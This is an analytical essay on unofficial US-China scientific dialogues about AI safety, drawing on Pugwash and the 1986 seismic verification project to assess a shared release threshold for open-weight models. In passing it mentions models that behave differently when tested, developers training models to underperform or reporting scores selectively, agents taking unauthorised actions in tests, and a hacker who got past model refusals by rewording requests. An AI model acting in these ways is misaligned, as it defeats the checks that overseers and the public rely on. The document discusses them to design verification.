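Soviet participants in Pugwash worked under stricter control. Archival documents cited in Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) show that in January 1960 the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences submitted to the Communist Party's Central Committee a proposal to send a delegation to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva. Kraft and colleagues mention a political scientist who doubted in 1971 that Pugwash was consistently non-governmental, because Communist countries sent official delegations.

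Historians have no comparable archive on the Chinese signatories of IDAIS, but the statements contain some evidence. The Chinese scientists have signed demands that go well beyond their government's policy, calling in 2024 for international audits and in 2026 for delays for dangerous open-weight models. None of the five statements criticises a particular Chinese or American policy. The signatories can evidently ask for more than the state has adopted, but it is unknown whether they could openly oppose its decisions.

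Close ties can also be useful, since a scientist who can't contradict a minister in public may be able to persuade one in private. Soviet physicists tried both approaches in the 1980s. Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who advised Mikhail Gorbachev from inside the system, urged him to stop requiring American limits on missile defence as a condition for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Andrei Sakharov, whom the Politburo had exiled for denouncing the invasion of Afghanistan, made the same argument openly at a Moscow forum in 1987. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, think Sakharov's public argument helped to change the Politburo's mind. IDAIS has Chinese signatories who advise the state, but none known for challenging it as Sakharov did.

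### Access in Beijing and in Washington

The scientists have had good access to officials in China. They presented the red lines to officials in March 2024. Concordia AI reports that Hinton, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining in July 2025. Chen is the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership. Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts don't reveal which risks they discussed.

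China's leaders also hear about these dangers from other people. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that summer's World AI Conference that systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control. He hadn't spoken publicly about such risks before. If he gave the Politburo a similar warning, the leaders' concern can't be credited to IDAIS alone.

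The signatories have had access in Washington mainly as individuals. Bengio and Russell testified before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting. But there is no public record of the group presenting a statement to senior officials under Biden or Trump, as it did in Beijing. It may have done so privately. None of the five meetings took place in the United States.

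American politicians also take a risk when they deal with such groups. Guest and colleagues report that Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with "communist stooges". An official who quotes a statement drafted partly in Beijing could face a similar attack today.

Access to leaders may also give scientists more influence in China than in the United States. Evangelista found that Soviet reforms after 1989 left disarmament campaigners freer to promote their policies but less able to get them carried out. By analogy, persuading one Chinese leader might achieve more than persuading several American senators, though China's government today differs from the Soviet one in many ways.

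### What an agreement would cost

Experts can prepare for an agreement by defining terms, designing tests and finding out which proposals the other side would reject outright. But governments still have to give up whatever the agreement forbids, and the US and Chinese governments both regard leadership in AI as a national interest. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries therefore have reason to resist a limit, since the leader wants to protect its advantage and the follower hopes to overtake it.

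The IDAIS statements offer governments little to offset this disadvantage. The Beijing signatories wanted countries to share the benefits of AI broadly, and most of the statements promise greater safety for everyone, but none proposes a specific exchange, such as looser American chip controls in return for Chinese limits on publishing weights. Chinese officials had complained about the chip controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, so the controls were an obvious subject for a bargain.

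Thomas Neff, an American physicist, proposed a bargain of this kind at an unofficial workshop on nuclear weapons in Washington in October 1991. The Soviet Union was sliding into a depression and had far more highly enriched uranium than it needed, so Neff suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that his country dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that between 1993 and 2013, Russia sold fuel made from 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia earned roughly $17 billion, and the fuel met about half the needs of American reactors. The deal also gave the United States less reason to fear that someone would steal the uranium.

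The IDAIS scientists could reply that neither country needs compensation for a safety agreement, because if a disaster would hurt both, each gains when the other holds back. That argument is sound, but each government also has to believe that the danger is serious and that it could detect cheating. Dong thinks neither side has enough evidence to trust the other. Beijing can't separate tests built around closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them, and Washington gets little reassurance from a Chinese promise that outsiders can't check. Dong therefore recommends developing ways to check safety claims instead of waiting for political trust.

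### What Pugwash contributed

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Like the IDAIS scientists, they came as individuals. The conferences continued for decades, and by the 1960s heads of state were sending messages of support. Pugwash and its long-serving secretary general, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

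Historians find Pugwash's influence hard to measure because the participants spoke in private and many of the relevant government papers are still secret. Kraft and colleagues think that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced some policies directly. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista concludes from Russian archives and interviews that such networks "at times played a crucial role" in moderating Soviet policy. But both governments tended to regard the scientists as amateurs, according to a review of the book in *Physics Today*.

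The best-known example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. If one country can stop some of the other's missiles, the other has a reason to build more, even though a defence can seem harmless. Soviet scientists discussed this argument with Americans at the Pugwash meetings, and some of the Soviets changed their minds and took the argument home to their government.

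It is less clear that their advice changed the outcome. Rani thinks Soviet leaders would have been about equally likely to agree to the limits whether or not they accepted the scientists' argument. The leaders already had other reasons to want a treaty, which gave the scientists a good opportunity to influence them. A historian of arms control commenting on the study also warned against drawing general conclusions from one of the most successful cases. Rani replied that the study was meant to show how much unofficial talks can achieve at their best, not what they usually achieve.

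It is also too early to call IDAIS a failure, because it is only three years old. Governments signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests six years after the first Pugwash conference, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty fifteen years after it. But AI is developing so fast that the scientists probably can't wait fifteen years.

### The seismic stations of 1986

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of up to five suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year, and the Soviet government refused. American opponents of a complete ban also claimed that the Soviets could make the tremor from an explosion 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavern.

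Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, but Reagan didn't stop American ones. That October, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own network to detect nuclear explosions. In May 1986, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), agreed to build three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project was meant to demonstrate that "verification is not an obstacle" to a ban.

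The project was nominally unofficial but needed approval from both governments. Velikhov sought permission before signing, and some members of the Politburo strongly opposed letting foreigners in. On 9 July, in the resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (CPSU CC, 1986), the party's leadership endorsed the agreement and told the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington of its support. The American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment the same day. A spokesman for the Soviet Academy told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that foreigners had never before been allowed within 100 kilometres of the test site.

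The seismologists used instruments that could record higher frequencies than the instruments normally used to study earthquakes, because a small explosion stands out more clearly at those frequencies. On a Norwegian recording from 1979, a distant earthquake fills the band from 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, but the band from 3.2 to 5.2 hertz shows a sharp peak from a nuclear test of only half a kiloton in Kazakhstan. The teams also used chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carried vibrations.

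On 8 August, Representative Edward Markey showed the first recording to the US House of Representatives. The House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton for a year, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from testing. But the Senate didn't have enough votes for a halt until 1992. Governments finished negotiating a complete ban in 1996, but it hasn't entered into force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't done so.

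Most of this account comes from people who ran the project, so it may overstate their role. Evangelista's research supports the broader claim that scientists and other advocates of disarmament influenced Soviet policy on testing. The project provided evidence that the two countries could verify a testing pause, but it didn't cause the Soviet pause, which had begun nine months before the agreement.

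Better evidence did not end the political dispute. Van der Vink and Paine describe how opponents of a nuclear test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw. Paine had worked in Congress for a halt to testing, so he was not neutral. Still, opponents of a limit on AI models could use the same tactic, since tests of models also have uncertainties.

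### What IDAIS lacked

Seismologists from either country could estimate an explosion's size in kilotons from the same recording of ground shaking, so the House could write a one-kiloton limit into its proposal. Scientists have no comparable unit for an AI system's ability to deceive people or help them make weapons.

The organisers could also draw on relationships that scientists had built over nearly thirty years. Velikhov had taken part in discussions linked to Pugwash, and became one of Gorbachev's close advisers after accompanying him to Britain in 1984. Some IDAIS signatories advise the Chinese government, but none is known to be a close adviser to a national leader.

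Perhaps most importantly, governments needed to know how each side could check on the other's nuclear testing, because Gorbachev had stopped testing and wanted the Americans to do the same. Pugwash had been useful in a similar way in January 1960, when Rotblat proposed a meeting to help resolve technical disagreements in the official test-ban talks. When the IDAIS scientists wrote their red lines in 2024, the two governments weren't negotiating limits on AI models and didn't need a test for them. Their plan in late 2026 to compare testing methods could create that need.

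Von Hippel and his co-authors learned from experience that demonstrations and visits get much more attention from governments than papers do. IDAIS has so far published statements. A closer equivalent to the seismic stations would be for Chinese and American laboratories to test the same model separately and compare their results. Such an experiment would still face problems the seismologists never had. Dong points out that developers update their models quickly and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

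### Delay, information and respectability

Critics of unofficial talks fear that a government could encourage its scientists to discuss safety in the hope that the other country would hold back while companies at home caught up. This is possible, but neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have slowed a project because of IDAIS.

Another worry is that participants will give away technical knowledge. IAPS's *Topics for track IIs* says policymakers are likely to be particularly concerned that talks could spread information about building AI systems with offensive uses. Such suspicions have some basis in history, including suspicions of the United States. Kraft and colleagues cite a historian's claim that intelligence gathering played a role in the scientific exchanges around Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to set rules against sharing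 technical details, pick participants who will follow those rules, and keep the discussion on broader concepts. IDAIS's published proposals are about testing and regulation and contain no instructions for building stronger models, but outsiders can't check what participants say in private.

Talks can also make a government look more responsible than it is. Some histories of the Cold War portray Western scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. In the resolution approving the seismic project, the Soviet leadership directed the party's propaganda department to promote it through an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report featuring the American scientists. But the project's stations also collected data that the Americans could examine for themselves. A joint statement doesn't provide such evidence, so a government that hosts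 a meeting may gain prestige without proving anything.

This criticism is partly fair to the two meetings in China, especially the one in Shanghai, which took place just before a conference that the Chinese premier opened. In March 2025, the United States also added the Beijing Academy of AI to a list of organisations subject to export restrictions. Guest and colleagues recognise that meeting people from a rival country can damage a participant's credibility at home. They suggest also inviting people from other countries and meeting in places on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland.

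They also recommend funders without a strong political position. Americans came to see Pugwash's first sponsor, the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, as so pro-Soviet that the organisers broke with him. IDAIS could have the opposite problem in Beijing, because its known funding comes from American foundations.

### Other unofficial channels

IDAIS is one of several unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the United States. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calls the recurring talks between experts from the two countries essential forums for candid discussion of safety and military AI. It mentions meetings in Thailand in 2024 and talks organised by Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

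The Tsinghua and Brookings group has also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because some terms are ambiguous. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either safety or security, so an official who promises to improve the *anquan* of AI might intend to protect people from the system or to protect the system from hackers. Two governments could sign the same sentence and later disagree about what they had promised. A glossary is easier for governments to accept than a red line because they can adopt a definition without restricting any of their companies. It is unclear whether either government has used the group's definitions.

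A workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with early warning and crises involving advanced AI. Concordia AI organised it with the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups, and the participants agreed not to reveal who had said what. Fourteen months later, Trump and Xi agreed on their channel for AI incidents. That agreement was closer to the workshop's subject than to the red lines, but there is no evidence that the workshop led to it. Confidential meetings like this one let people speak more freely, but they can't put public pressure on governments as the IDAIS statements can.

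### Which limits mattered most

The best-supported explanation for the scientists' limited influence is that both governments want to lead in AI. As far as is known, the scientists had much better access in Beijing than in Washington, yet neither government stops its companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. If poor access had been the main obstacle, China would probably have gone further than the United States towards preventing this, though two countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

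The next limit was the lack of an agreed measurement. Officials would have to define the red lines themselves, as researchers did. Even a good measurement would not have been enough. Seismologists could detect small nuclear tests in 1986, but the Senate took six years to support a halt.

Weak access in Washington may also have limited the scientists' influence, but the evidence is mostly an absence of public records. Who took part is better documented, though there is little sign that officials rejected the statements because of who signed them. Political pressure on the Chinese signatories is harder to assess because nobody outside the meetings knows what they would have said without it. The claims that IDAIS delayed a government's work or leaked valuable secrets have the least support, since no public evidence shows either happened.

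## Whether a shared release threshold could work

In June 2026 two researchers suggested that China and the United States begin their cooperation on AI safety with open models. Kristy Loke studies Chinese AI policy at MATS, a research training programme, and Stephen Casper is a computer scientist who works on safeguards for AI. The argument that Loke and Casper (2026) made in The Wire China has three premises:

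- Both governments value open models.
- Both fear that third parties will misuse them.
- Anyone can inspect published weights, so each country can check whether the other's companies meet a standard without having to trust them.

Loke and Casper conclude that open models are a practical first subject for joint standards. A working group of technical and policy experts would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods, and its work could lead to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. They mention limits on capability only as a possible later step. A release threshold would be a much bigger commitment for both governments than a working group, so the case for it must be stronger.

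### What the two governments have in common

The first premise is well supported, since both governments have made open models part of their industrial policy. But each mainly values its own country's models. Loke and Casper note that Chinese policymakers welcome open models partly because these models weaken the effect of American limits on chip exports, while American officials worry about China's lead in them. By late October the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Washington could therefore want a limit on Chinese weights for commercial as well as safety reasons, and Beijing would probably suspect this.

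The premise still gives both governments a reason to cooperate. Loke and Casper expect that serious incidents involving open models would cause a public backlash in both countries, and compare such an event to Chernobyl. A government that wants its country's open models to keep spreading might agree to withhold the few most dangerous ones.

There is also good evidence that both governments fear misuse. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated Chinese think tank tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. American officials test open models too. But the two governments haven't agreed on how much misuse is too much. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said that minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When asked what they would be, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according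 to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The third premise is true of models that are already public. A laboratory in Beijing can download an American open model, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and test it without asking permission. But if a standard required developers to filter hazardous material out of the training data, inspectors would need to know how the developer had trained the model, which the weights don't fully reveal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions that parties to an agreement may want to check this.

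The bigger problem for a release threshold is that inspection after publication comes too late. Seismologists also detected underground nuclear tests only afterwards, but a test was a step towards a better weapon, while publishing a dangerous model hands it to anyone who downloads it. Inspection could still deter cheating, because everyone would know which company had published the model, but it would only weakly deter a company or government that thought a single release was worth the diplomatic damage.

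### Testing weights that are still secret

A release threshold therefore requires testing a model before publishing its weights. If the model passes, the company loses little by having shown the weights to testers a few weeks early, because everyone will soon have them. But if it fails, the testers hold a copy of a model that is too dangerous to publish, and the company has shown an unreleased product to outsiders. Given that risk, neither government is likely to let the other have its companies' weights.

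Dong would rather build ways to check safety claims than wait for political trust, and wants independent testers to run repeatable tests of a model's most troubling abilities before its release. Testers could do this in at least three ways without giving the weights to the other country.

The least intrusive option is for each country to evaluate its own companies' models with tests that both countries have written. This would catch a developer that chose easy tests or tried to hide a bad result from its own government, but not a government that reported a false score to protect a national company. It might also miss a developer that trained its model to do badly on the agreed tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, recommends keeping test materials secure so that developers can't game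 them. Each country could withhold some tasks until the day of the test.

A developer could also report selectively. Suppose the rule allows at most 12 completed attacks in 100 runs, like the draft rule for cyberattacks described earlier, and a model's true success rate is 18%. The model has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. A developer that secretly repeated the test ten times and reported only the lowest score would have a roughly even chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Registering each official test in advance would help only if someone could check that the developer hadn't practised.

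In the second method, an institute in a third country does the testing. Singapore is one candidate, since it hosted the meetings behind the *Singapore Consensus* and has an AI safety institute. Outside testers would catch false scores, selective reporting and half-hearted testing by developers. A developer could still submit one model and publish another, but with open weights this is easy to detect. The institute records a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if even one weight changes. After publication, anyone can compute the hash of the downloaded files and compare it with the institute's.

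An outside institute would still miss abilities that it didn't know how to bring out, or that the model hid because it detected the test. It would also have to protect the weights from spies and contain the models during testing, which is difficult even for experienced testers. Dong cites an August report by the UK AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during controlled tests.

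The third method is to repeat the tests after publication. This needs no cooperation from the developer, and it would expose a false score or a swapped model if the difference was large. It can't undo the release, and it is poor at catching small lies. If a developer reported 12 completed attacks in 100 runs and other testers later counted 18, the gap could be luck, since two sets of 100 runs with the same true success rate would differ by at least that much about 28% of the time. With 500 runs each, a gap of the same proportion (60 against 90) would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but 500 runs would cost about $42,500 at the earlier estimate of about $85 a run. The testers would also have to use the original software, since better tools can raise a model's score.

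These methods work best together. An outside test before publication could stop a dangerous release, and repeating the test afterwards would show whether the institute had tested the right model and tested it properly.

### How much a proof can prove

Cryptography might make the first method more believable. As Dong points out, a developer can already use it to prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such a proof could show that a particular model got a particular score on the agreed tests, but not that the tests were hard enough or that the score reflected the model's full capabilities.

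Testers could also run their tests inside protected hardware, which would hide the weights from them and the tests from the developer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this as nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between countries. China would also have reason to distrust a protected chip designed by an American company. Testers of open models also need to retrain them as an attacker would, which is harder than asking questions and recording the answers.

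Proof that a model passed a test is only as informative as the test, and the science of testing is immature even when testers have full access to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes testing models after malicious retraining as uncommon in practice, and it remains unclear how to estimate the worst that someone could make a published model do.

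Dong accepts that verification has limits and that countries will keep arguing about where to put red lines. Once both sides share a limit, verification can help establish whether a model exceeded it. Dong also thinks a single certificate is not enough and wants continuous checks, including tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Such records would suit closed models, whose developers control every copy, but they wouldn't work for downloaded weights, because a criminal can turn the recording off.

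Many experts in both countries favour cooperating on this kind of work. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* calls carefully defined risk thresholds an "area of mutual interest", meaning that rivals could share them without losing much. It compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The 2026 edition, with participants from 13 countries, extends the idea to managing the risks of open-weight models. Its contributors include employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

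This is evidence of broad support for research, but not independent support for the arguments above, because Casper was a lead writer of the 2026 edition, Loke contributed to it, and Dong contributed to the first. The comparison with aircraft fits shared tests better than a shared limit. Boeing can share safety information with Airbus and still sell its aircraft, but a company whose model exceeds a release threshold has to give up the release.

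### Who would lose by a limit on weights

A limit on publishing weights would mainly restrict the companies that publish them, and most of the strongest of these are Chinese. Loke and Casper report that Chinese companies' models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, although China blocks the site. OpenAI and Anthropic could continue selling access to their strongest models, and they might gain customers, since open models compete with theirs on price. Global Times reported that in autumn 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5.

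A Chinese company could also keep its weights private and sell access, but it would probably lose more by doing so than an American company would. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust and worldwide adoption, while reducing their revenue. Foreign customers who won't send their data to a Chinese server can run the published weights themselves or use them through a company they trust. Microsoft, for example, has offered DeepSeek's R1 on its own cloud service.

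Chinese negotiators could also object that closed models, like open ones, help criminals. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of the developers' policies, and the hacker got around these by rewording his requests. An American could reply that the developer of a closed model can close such an account and improve its filters. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't justify leaving closed models out of an agreement.

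One way to balance the burden is to require closed developers to run the same tests, publish the scores and report serious incidents, including those involving models that only their own staff use. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* warns that unseen internal use could be a barrier to international agreements, because some of the most consequential uses of AI happen before the public knows a model exists. Chinese testers could check the published scores for a model on general sale by buying access and repeating the tests. They couldn't do this with models that developers restrict to approved American organisations, and those models are likely to be the most dangerous.

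American companies could object that they would be telling a rival how strong their unreleased models are, and that an incident report could reveal a weakness for others to exploit. Chinese companies could object that disclosure causes an American company some embarrassment, while withholding weights loses them a market. Reporting scores in broad bands and delaying the details of an incident until engineers have fixed the weakness would reduce the American concern, but it would strengthen the Chinese objection because American companies would be giving up even less.

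A better exchange might give Chinese companies another way to reach foreign customers. Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times. Under an agreement, foreign cloud companies could run a Chinese model whose weights were too dangerous to release, check who was using it and block attacks. The Chinese company would keep much of its foreign business, but it would have to trust the cloud company with its weights. The US government would also have to accept a larger role for Chinese models just after removing DeepSeek from its agencies.

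Looser limits on chips would be worth more to China. If open models help China cope with the chip controls, limiting weights while the controls stayed in place would make them harder to cope with. Critics in Washington would reply that more chips would help China train stronger models, including the dangerous ones the agreement was meant to contain. Washington would probably reject a large concession on chips, and a small one might not satisfy Beijing.

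If American open models catch up with Chinese ones, a shared threshold would limit Nvidia, Reflection and Amazon as well as Moonshot and Alibaba. That might make an agreement seem fairer to China but harder for the United States to accept, because the Trump administration wants American open-model companies to succeed.

### Other publishers and existing copies

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments wouldn't restrict companies in other countries. The French company Mistral, for instance, could keep publishing weights after American and Chinese companies had stopped. The European Union could add the same tests to its voluntary code of practice without joining the agreement. The code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, covers open models and encourages safeguards before release. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral had committed to it, though a voluntary code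 couldn't by itself keep weights private.

Countries without leading AI companies would have less say. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) describes the uncertainty that even China's proposed licences create for Indian businesses running Chinese models on their own computers. Xi has offered the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, an open-source AI community, which The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) presents as an alternative to costly Western systems. If he agreed with Washington to withhold the best Chinese weights, these countries could fairly complain that the two richest AI powers had made the decision for them. Access through a supervised service would partly address this complaint, but a bank that can't send its data abroad would still need the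 weights.

No agreement could recall models people have already downloaded. Uren considers keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. He is right that better defences are necessary whether or not weights are released. He also shows that ordinary hacking no longer requires the newest models, so limiting releases would do little to reduce it.

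His argument is less convincing for abilities that no open model has yet. Even if a public model can find some security flaws, it is still useful to withhold one that can take over a whole network. If a limit delayed such a model's publication by a year, defenders would have another year to repair their systems. The delay would be much shorter if someone stole the weights or a company elsewhere published an equally capable model. A sensible limit would therefore apply only to models more capable than those people can already download, and governments would have to expect it to delay the spread of an ability, not prevent it permanently.

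### Three forms of agreement

Two governments could coordinate in a loose or a strict way. In order of increasing strictness, the main possibilities are:

| Form | What it requires | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A common test suite with separate national limits | Agreed tests, an agreed level of effort and an exchange of results | Comparable scores and early warning, but not the same decision |
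| Matching national limits, announced in parallel | All of the above, the same limit, and a legal power in each country to stop a release | The same decision, for as long as both governments keep the limit |
| A binding agreement | All of the above, outside testing, and rules for changing the limit and responding to violations | The same decision, which neither government may change alone |

Suppose a Chinese company wants to publish a model. Testers first retrain it as an attacker might, and it then completes the UK institute's simulated network attack in 18 of 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 27%. A model passes if the whole interval is below the limit.

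The United States and China might use the same test suite but set different limits, with the American limit at 20% and the Chinese limit at 30%. A Chinese company's model that scored between the two would fail in the United States but pass in China, so the company could publish the weights and Americans could download them the same day. The American government would know the score beforehand and could warn hospitals and power companies. An American company with the same model would have to keep its weights private while its Chinese competitor published. It would then have a strong argument for raising the American limit to 30%, so separate limits could drift towards the looser one.

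If both governments announce a limit of 20%, the Chinese company has to withhold the weights. Two months later, a French company publishes a model with the same score. The Chinese company asks for an exception, and Beijing can grant one that afternoon. Washington can do the same for its own companies. Either government could also keep the limit but enforce it loosely, since each still tests its own companies' models. If the Chinese company had reported 12 completed attacks instead of 18, it would have passed. Other testers could measure the true rate after the release, but 100 runs would probably be too few to prove that anyone had lied.

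Parallel announcements would suit two leaders who dislike treaties. Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military decisions without signing anything, according to AsiaOne, but a release threshold would have to be exact, unlike the vague principle they agreed on. Both governments would also need new legal powers, because American testing is voluntary and the proposed Chinese licence for published weights would be automatic.

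Under a binding agreement, the company would first send the model to an institute in a third country. The institute would count 18 completed attacks and tell both governments that the model had failed. The company could reduce the model's cyber capabilities and apply again, but it couldn't publish this version. When the French model appeared, the two governments would have to review the limit together. They could also agree in advance to raise the limit as defences improved, which would give the agreement some of the flexibility that Liu Chong wants from his response levels. If the company published anyway, Beijing would have to penalise it, but the weights would still be public.

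This form would give each government the most assurance, but it is the least likely to be adopted. The Daily Jagran reported that Trump told the APEC leaders the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. He also rejected global regulation, and giving a foreign institute a say over American releases would come close to that, even under a treaty between only two countries. China would have to give up part of its main advantage in AI by accepting a limit that would at first restrict mostly its own companies.

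A common test suite is much more realistic. The two governments already expect to exchange methods for testing models before release, and Bessent presented their dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could try the tests on models that are already public, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, so neither would have to reveal a secret. For example, an American and a Chinese laboratory could run the same attack 100 times on the same weights. If they counted 18 and 20 successes, their governments could start to discuss a limit, but if they counted 5 and 40, the laboratories would first have to find out why their results differed.
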